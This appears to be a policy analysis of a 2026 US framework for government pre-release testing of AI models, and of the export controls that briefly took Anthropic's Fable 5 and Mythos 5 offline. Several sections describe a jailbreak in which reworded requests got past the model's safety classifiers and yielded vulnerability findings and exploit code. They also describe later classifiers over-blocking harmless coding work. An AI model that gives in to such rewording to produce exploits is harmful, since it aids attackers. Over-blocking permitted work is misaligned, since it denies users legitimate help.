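The government's access period of up to 30 days ends when the first outside organisations receive the model, though news reports often get this wrong. CBS News wrote that the order asks for access up to 30 days before companies release their models, and its earlier report, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, referred specifically to release to the public. The order's reference to "other" trusted partners implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets the model before the rest. The order sets no length for the stage in which only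 trusted partners have the model, so the public may get it weeks or months later, or never. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered officials two days would still be within the order's terms.

Developers can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to protect critical infrastructure. The Federal Register text contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements about the choice.

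A model that crosses the threshold becomes eligible for government access and a joint choice of partners. The order does not provide for a verdict on the model, and section 3 gives officials no power to refuse its release. Officials also have no deadline for finishing their tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

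### How far the disclaimer reaches

Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance, which looks reassuring to a developer. An official could not cite section 3 as authority to require approval before release.

The official could still cite another legal authority. Section 3(c) withholds authorisation only under section 3 and does not forbid anything. Section 5(a), which covers the whole order, preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". BIS's power to require export licences comes from the Export Control Reform Act, so section 3(c) does not affect it. The Commerce Department relied on export controls in its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order.

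The order and the letter are legally compatible, though critics can reasonably call them contradictory as a political matter. Clauses like section 5(a) are standard in executive orders and are meant to stop an order from accidentally narrowing a statute. A developer that relied on section 3(c) as a promise could not have enforced it, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights against the government.

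The disclaimer still gives developers some protection. If an agency told a company that it had to submit a model under the order, the company could cite the disclaimer, and a court would probably agree. To protect developers further, Trump would have had to tell agencies not to use any of their existing powers to delay a model's release, and he or a successor could have withdrawn that instruction at any time.

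### One model from request to release

Suppose an American company, Orrin Labs, has trained a model called Plover that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Orrin keeps the weights private. It plans to give selected customers access to Plover on 31 March and the public access on 12 May.

In February Orrin asks the government whether Plover is covered. The NSA runs its benchmark and finds that Plover is. Officials get access on 1 March. Orrin proposes 40 customers as trusted partners, and officials ask it to add several water utilities and drop a foreign bank. The partners receive Plover on 31 March. The public receives it six weeks later, when the government has had it for 72 days. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, officials would first see Plover on 12 April, twelve days after the partners.

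The framework itself is secret, so the requests in this table follow the outline in the order.

| Step | What federal law requires | What the framework asks | If Orrin declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: designation | Nothing | Ask whether Plover is covered and let officials test it | No penalty; officials may first test Plover after its release |
| 1 March: government access | Nothing, unless Orrin has promised access in a contract | Up to 30 days of access on agreed terms | No penalty; private partners see Plover before the government does |
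| March: choice of partners | No approval of partners in general; export controls or sanctions may restrict foreign ones | Choose the partners together with officials | Orrin chooses its own partners |
| 31 March: release to partners | The same limits on foreign partners | Begin after the government's access period | Orrin can begin earlier |
| 12 May: public release | No general federal approval | Nothing | Not applicable |

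BIS could send Orrin a letter demanding an export licence at any of these steps if it believed that export-control law covered Plover. It could do so even if Orrin had agreed to every request, because the order does not rule out restrictions on a tested model. Cooperation may still be prudent, since officials who have spent a month with a model and discussed its safeguards with its developers are less likely to panic about it than officials who learn of its abilities from the news.

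### The August framework

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and the index that Bot Mutiny describes lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that leading companies had not seen the details when officials invited them to a meeting on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports that participants reviewed a "current draft" there, so the text may not have been final.

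The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and declined to disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. A company that the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to take part without having read the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview, and that groups from both left and right had asked for the framework to be published.

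According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told companies at the meeting that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This exempts the leading Chinese developers, who would have been unlikely to volunteer, and any American company that publishes its weights. The government can download such a model and test it without permission, but only after release, when nobody can withdraw it. Testing before release, if it is useful at all, is therefore most useful for these models. Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a light approach, arguing that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process.

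Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later in September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October ONCD replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

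The government has given inconsistent reasons for keeping the framework secret. A White House spokesperson had argued that "just because things are unclassified" the government need not "broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The October letter instead cites national security, among other grounds, for withholding it. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so perhaps part of the document was classified all along, or officials classified it later. Classifying a benchmark is easy to justify, but it is harder to see why confidentiality terms and the steps for submitting a model should be secret. The text was still unpublished in early November.

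### Who takes part

On 27 August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in Maryland that the agency was seeking "access to all the models" and was talking to several developers about the testing scheme. He did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that he also did not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

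Kosiba was speaking about buying AI as well as testing it. Three days after signing the order, Trump had told defence and intelligence agencies in a separate memorandum to get the best models to their staff quickly. The NSA is therefore both a tester and a prospective customer, and a developer may find it hard to refuse testing without hurting its chances of a sale. Developers may also wonder what the agency does with the flaws a model finds, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

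OpenAI is the clearest known participant. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework existed. Anthropic commented on the draft framework, but there is no public confirmation that it has submitted a model under the final version. Companies do not have to disclose whether they take part, and neither they nor the government has to publish results.

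The withheld records contain better evidence that the scheme is in use. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of them are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received, so companies apparently submitted lists and officials replied with the names they had cleared. The index does not show how often officials rejected a name or which companies were involved. But the messages began five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were clearing partners before the rules were finished.

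CAISI's role has become less certain. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its agreements with developers are valuable partly because technical staff judge the models. If those staff answer to political advisers, a company in a dispute with the administration has less reason to trust their assessment.

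### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the scheme is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration now decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He says that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June and concluded that refusing to cooperate was risky.

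Conner's main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The general release followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. Lee (2026) had already reached the same conclusion as Conner in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, written while the general release was still on hold.

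This example goes beyond anything in section 3. The order provides for a joint choice of early partners, but it gives officials no say over when a model is released to the public. The first clearance message is dated 25 June, which also fits OpenAI's account, though the index does not connect the two.

On the other hand, OpenAI would have broken no law by launching on 26 June as planned. The framework does not require companies to apply, let officials refuse, or punish companies that go ahead anyway, as a licensing system normally would. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and expects gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The exemption for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with a general licensing system, since an American developer can avoid the scheme by publishing its weights. The delay to GPT-5.6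 was only 13 days, which a company might accept to keep good relations with the government or because it shared the government's worry about hacking.

Still, a request carries more weight when the official making it has other powers. Lewis Brisbois, a law firm with no obvious political stake in the dispute, also thinks participation may prove nearly mandatory, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. No developer is publicly known to have released a model after the government asked it to wait, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. For now, Conner's description fits a few companies with closed frontier models much better than it fits the whole industry.

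For those companies, the arrangement may even be worse than a licence. An applicant for a licence usually has published criteria, a written decision and some way to appeal, while a developer that receives a phone call from the White House has none of these. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He also worries about favouritism, since an administration could secretly clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went ahead. He has no evidence that either has happened, but under the current secrecy outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

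Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Cairncross's objection to slow regulation has less force against such a power, because an official could use it within hours and would have to justify it afterwards.

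## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Conner traces developers' fear of refusing the White House to what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Most accounts agree on the order of events, but the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was and whether Anthropic had refused to deal with it.

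### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released both products on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

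The government had some contact with Fable 5 before the launch, though how much is uncertain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company spent the preceding weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. It says that none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic notified officials of the release date several times and that they did not object. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites another person close to Anthropic who says that the government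 approved the release.

All three claims come from Anthropic's side. The claim about testing is easy to believe, since CAISI had a standing agreement with the company. The claim of approval is more doubtful because no official had formal power to give it, and when an agency is told a date and doesn't respond, people can easily remember that as consent.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post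 report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that part of the government already wanted.

### From Amazon's report to the ultimatum

Press reports soon named Amazon as the source of the jailbreak report, and Anthropic confirmed it on 30 June. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials what the company's researchers had found, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call arranged for something else, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*,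 Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked the company for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, but what they reported is not public.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss a response. Officials then tried to reach Amodei and said they were told he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon and were on the phone with him within 75 minutes.

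An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, mentioning a "national security threat" without details. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow, but they were not persuaded.

Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, reports that senior officials have described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. This account can be reconciled with the 90-minute ultimatum, because Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline, and the two sides were talking for much of the afternoon. Accounts of the morning still conflict, because an administration official told Axios that the talks with Anthropic had begun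 early on Friday.

### What Lutnick wrote

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. For the four days before that, the public knew it mainly from descriptions, so commentators had to infer its legal basis.

The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Lutnick signed the letter, which was addressed to Amodei. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the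 requirement took effect immediately and would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter, and Anthropic could apply through the bureau's usual online portal.

Lutnick gave little explanation. He cited legal powers over emerging technologies and military-intelligence uses, and a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain how they would do so or what they would use the models for. The restriction was also much broader than that risk, since it applied equally to a British hospital, a Canadian student and a Russian spy. Anthropic already prohibited access from inside China.

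### From a ban on foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

The letter did not prohibit Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off because it could not tell them apart from everyone else. Under export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, so it could have helped Anthropic block users in France but not a French engineer working in Ohio. Payment cards and email addresses do not reveal citizenship either. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, and Anthropic may never learn who they are.

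Anthropic could perhaps have checked users' passports if it had been given several weeks, but it had one evening, and every answer Fable 5 sent to a foreigner in the meantime might have counted as a violation. It could not rely on licences either. Individual licences suit a company that ships a few machines to known buyers, but they do not work for a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

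The letter also covered the company's foreign employees, even those in the San Francisco office, because the government treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault that worried the government.

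Mythos 5 had a short list of known partners, so Anthropic could in principle have asked each American partner to deny its foreign staff access. When the Commerce Department partly lifted the controls two weeks later, it exempted the foreign employees of the partners it approved. Officials had apparently accepted that restricting access by nationality was impractical even within institutions they trusted.

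By about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The two accounts

David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. He had been Trump's AI czar and by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. Other officials were harsher, and one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

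| Point in dispute | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak allowed | Access to the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and so the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities |
| Comparison with other models | No other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos | Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities |
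| The request before the letter | Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes and gave only verbal evidence |
| The decision to use export controls | A reluctant step against a company that put its consumer product before safety | A misunderstanding, and a standard that would halt new releases across the industry |

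Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay earlier in June.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The public evidence mostly favours Anthropic on this point, though the company supplied a good deal of it.

The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believes she was the only outside expert to have done so. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes researchers who gave the models code with known flaws and code with new flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for security work but helped when the researchers reworded it, and they then had to do several steps by hand. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive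 work. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic did choose her as a reader, and she has spent years arguing for looser export rules on security tools. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

Her description largely settles that the flaws were already known, since the researchers had either picked them from public records or planted them. But a test of this kind is also limited as evidence for Anthropic. It shows that a safeguard failed, but gives little indication of how many unknown flaws an attacker could have found by the same method.

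Moussouris goes too far when she denies that there was any bypass. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block this sort of request, and the researchers got round them. The company's first statement, on 12 June, was also incomplete, because it mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities. Amazon's concerns centred on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, according to people familiar with the concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had produced such code in one case.

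The company then compared Fable 5 with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These are Anthropic's own tests, but anyone with the report and an ordinary account could repeat most of them, so Anthropic would have been reckless to invent results that the government could easily check. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the government's own specialists disagreed with Sacks that the safeguards had failed.

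A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but did not say of what. The agency may have confirmed only that the technique worked, which Anthropic accepts. No public evidence shows that the jailbreak gave anyone the full abilities of Mythos.

The officials' alarm on 11 June was still understandable. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, so if the safeguards are easy to defeat, Anthropic has in effect released a model it considers too dangerous for the public to everybody. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that risks this large could prompt government intervention if they came from other technologies. Such a risk would justify an urgent investigation, and perhaps a pause of a few days while experts worked out how far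 the technique went. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline for over two weeks once they had examined the technique.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. Amodei spent the afternoon arguing, and the model stayed online until the letter arrived. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

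It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw by that deadline was in effect a demand to withdraw. Anthropic built a fix over the following two weeks, which suggests it was willing once it had time. But it may have been unwilling on the Friday, since its executives were telling officials that the report revealed no defect in Fable's safeguards.

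On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, what evidence they had shared, and whether they had tested rival models against the same standard. Even legislators who followed AI closely did not yet have these basic facts.

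### Suspicions about China and about motive

Semafor reported that officials also suspected Chinese involvement. Nolan's summary of the story says they suspected a China-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware's summary says they suspected the group of gaining access to Mythos. It was unclear what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, but it would help explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence.

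Critics suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that it vindicated his decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The administration also had no plans to restrict other models, even though Anthropic said they could do what Amazon had reported. The evidence against revenge is that Hegseth does not appear among the officials reported to have been on the calls, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the administration lifted the controls in under three weeks. Ill will probably made officials less patient with Amodei's arguments, but it isn't needed to explain why they acted.

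### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Cairncross joined them. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

A settlement was difficult partly because officials had described its terms differently. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not meet that condition with a patch. In other reports, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer has. A source in another Axios story, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the solution might be an "attitude fix".

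On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a common method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. A customer sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, too soon for the case to have had much influence.

### Mythos 5 returns first

The Commerce Department first restored some access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that adequate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use it. He said nothing about Fable 5. An annex listed the partners, more than 100 US institutions including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these institutions, their foreign employees or its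 own foreign staff. Lutnick added that the company had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes.

Bringing the models back in this order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using them. A hundred vetted institutions are easier to trust with a powerful model than the whole public with a restricted version of it. The sequence fits less well with the claim that Amazon's jailbreak was the main problem, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to break.

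### The terms for Fable 5

On Tuesday 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick's letter, which 9to5Mac quotes, linked the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks in the models, help officials draw up procedures for later releases, and tell them about any malicious use it discovered.

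Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day:

- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and have its own staff work alongside the testers.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
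- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Part of this continued existing work with CAISI, and part resembled what Trump had requested in Executive Order 14409. But on 2 June Anthropic could have refused the request with little consequence. By the end of the month, it was making promises to a department that had shut down its best products and could do so again with another letter. No published term covers what happens if Anthropic breaks a promise. The company did not publicly promise to wait for approval before releasing a model, although the procedures it agreed to work out with officials could come to require that.

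Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's measurement. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but at least partly right about the harm to defenders. The classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, and Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms.

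Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds regained access soon after.

Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model, but as of 30 June it had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with officials on access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. On 1 July the company reported that access to both models was restored, but it did not specify whether those partners were included.

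## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before any court had decided whether it had the power to impose them. Export law covers items that leave the country and technology shown to foreigners. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. If that use is not an export, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could restrict who handled a copy of the model but not who used it, and most of his letter had no legal basis.

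### How one letter creates a licence requirement

In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, Congress gave the president the power to control exports of goods, software and technology, along with certain high-risk activities of Americans. The president must use this power mainly through the Commerce Department. The department keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them and investigates violations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

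BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost everything in the United States, and almost everything of American origin abroad, is "subject to the EAR". This gives BIS jurisdiction, but exporters can still ship most items without a licence. They need one only if another rule requires it because of the item, its destination, its recipient or its use.

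An is-informed letter adds such a rule for one company, under sections of the EAR each covering a particular risk. BIS does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or put the product on the control list. A competitor with a similar product can keep selling it.

Getting a licence takes longer than imposing the requirement for one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications alongside BIS, under procedures from a 1995 executive order that Congress endorsed in ECRA. BIS can send a letter requiring a licence without their agreement. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told a House committee that the Anthropic letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to.

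Kessler also told the committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though neither side has published an assessment.

Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, but even for an honest mistake a company can owe a civil fine of up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the company from exporting. Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case. If every answer to a foreigner counted as a violation, Anthropic could in theory have owed $3 billion for ten thousand answers. Real settlements are usually far below the maximum, but few companies would take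 that risk.

Before June 2026, BIS had used these letters in AI mainly to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier limits. These letters also took effect at once, but they clearly concerned exports, because chips are physically shipped and BIS named particular destinations. Within weeks of the 2022 letters, BIS also issued a public rule that covered every chipmaker, whereas it published no general rule on access to models after the Anthropic letter.

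### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of ECRA.

BIS created the controls in section 744.22 in 2021 to keep American products away from certain foreign military intelligence services, such as Russia's GRU. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a service or support its weapons and equipment. The services must belong to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country under the strictest American controls, such as Iran or North Korea. The section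 covers only intelligence bodies of the armed forces or a national guard, and other government spy agencies come under a separate section.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for seeing a risk. The section also applies to "diversion", so BIS can restrict exports to countries that aren't listed. For example, BIS can require a licence for a sale to a trader in Dubai if the goods are likely to end up in Moscow. A defender of the letter could argue that a Fable 5 account is even easier to pass on than a crate of electronics.

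This argument might support controls on resellers or suspicious accounts, but it does not easily extend to every foreigner. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the section that way. The application procedure is also poorly suited to such a broad control. An applicant must report everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. A hospital in Leeds would have faced that presumption even though it had no military-intelligence use or user to report.

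BIS had a narrower power that better fitted the stated danger. Its 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, also restricts what Americans may do to support military-intelligence users, even if the items involved are not subject to the EAR. BIS could probably have used it to forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU without treating a prompt as an export. But such an order would not have affected the hospital's account, and it would have changed little in China, where Anthropic already prohibited access.

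Section 4817(b)(1) looks like a better basis for the government because it mentions this kind of letter, but it covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The commerce secretary must set controls on that technology, including interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", according to the text on LegalFix. Under subsection (a), the president leads a regular process with the commerce, defence, energy and state secretaries to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, according to the official text on GovInfo. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

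There is no public sign that frontier models went through this process. The four members of Congress asked in their letter to Lutnick whether the department had followed it and, if not, why the department thought it could skip it. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters may be correct for section 744.22, but section 4817 has its own procedure.

The government could reply that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning, and that an interim control is of little use if it takes months to prepare. Speed does matter, but in 2018 BIS was asking the public what it should control, and a category as broad as "AI" would be a weak basis for restricting two particular products eight years later.

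Even if Lutnick was right about the risk and the procedure, both provisions let BIS require licences only for exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Neither provision changes the meaning of "export".

### What counts as an export

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines two main kinds of export. The first is the actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The second, called a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A deemed export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so releasing technology to an Indian engineer who has become a permanent resident of Canada counts as an export to Canada. ECRA defines "export" in nearly the same words, which makes it hard for BIS to widen the term by amending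 its own regulations.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares the technology in speech or writing. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. For example, a foreign visitor can walk past a machine in a factory without learning how to build it. Fable 5 users learn even less about the model because they never see its weights, architecture or source code.

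The deemed export rule also excludes object code, which software tools produce from the source code that programmers write. Computers can run object code, but people can hardly read it. A company in Texas can give a foreign employee the object code of a controlled program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct part of the source code from it.

BIS applied similar reasoning to cloud computing in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that a company renting out computing power is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The cloud industry had relied on this view for nearly twenty years.

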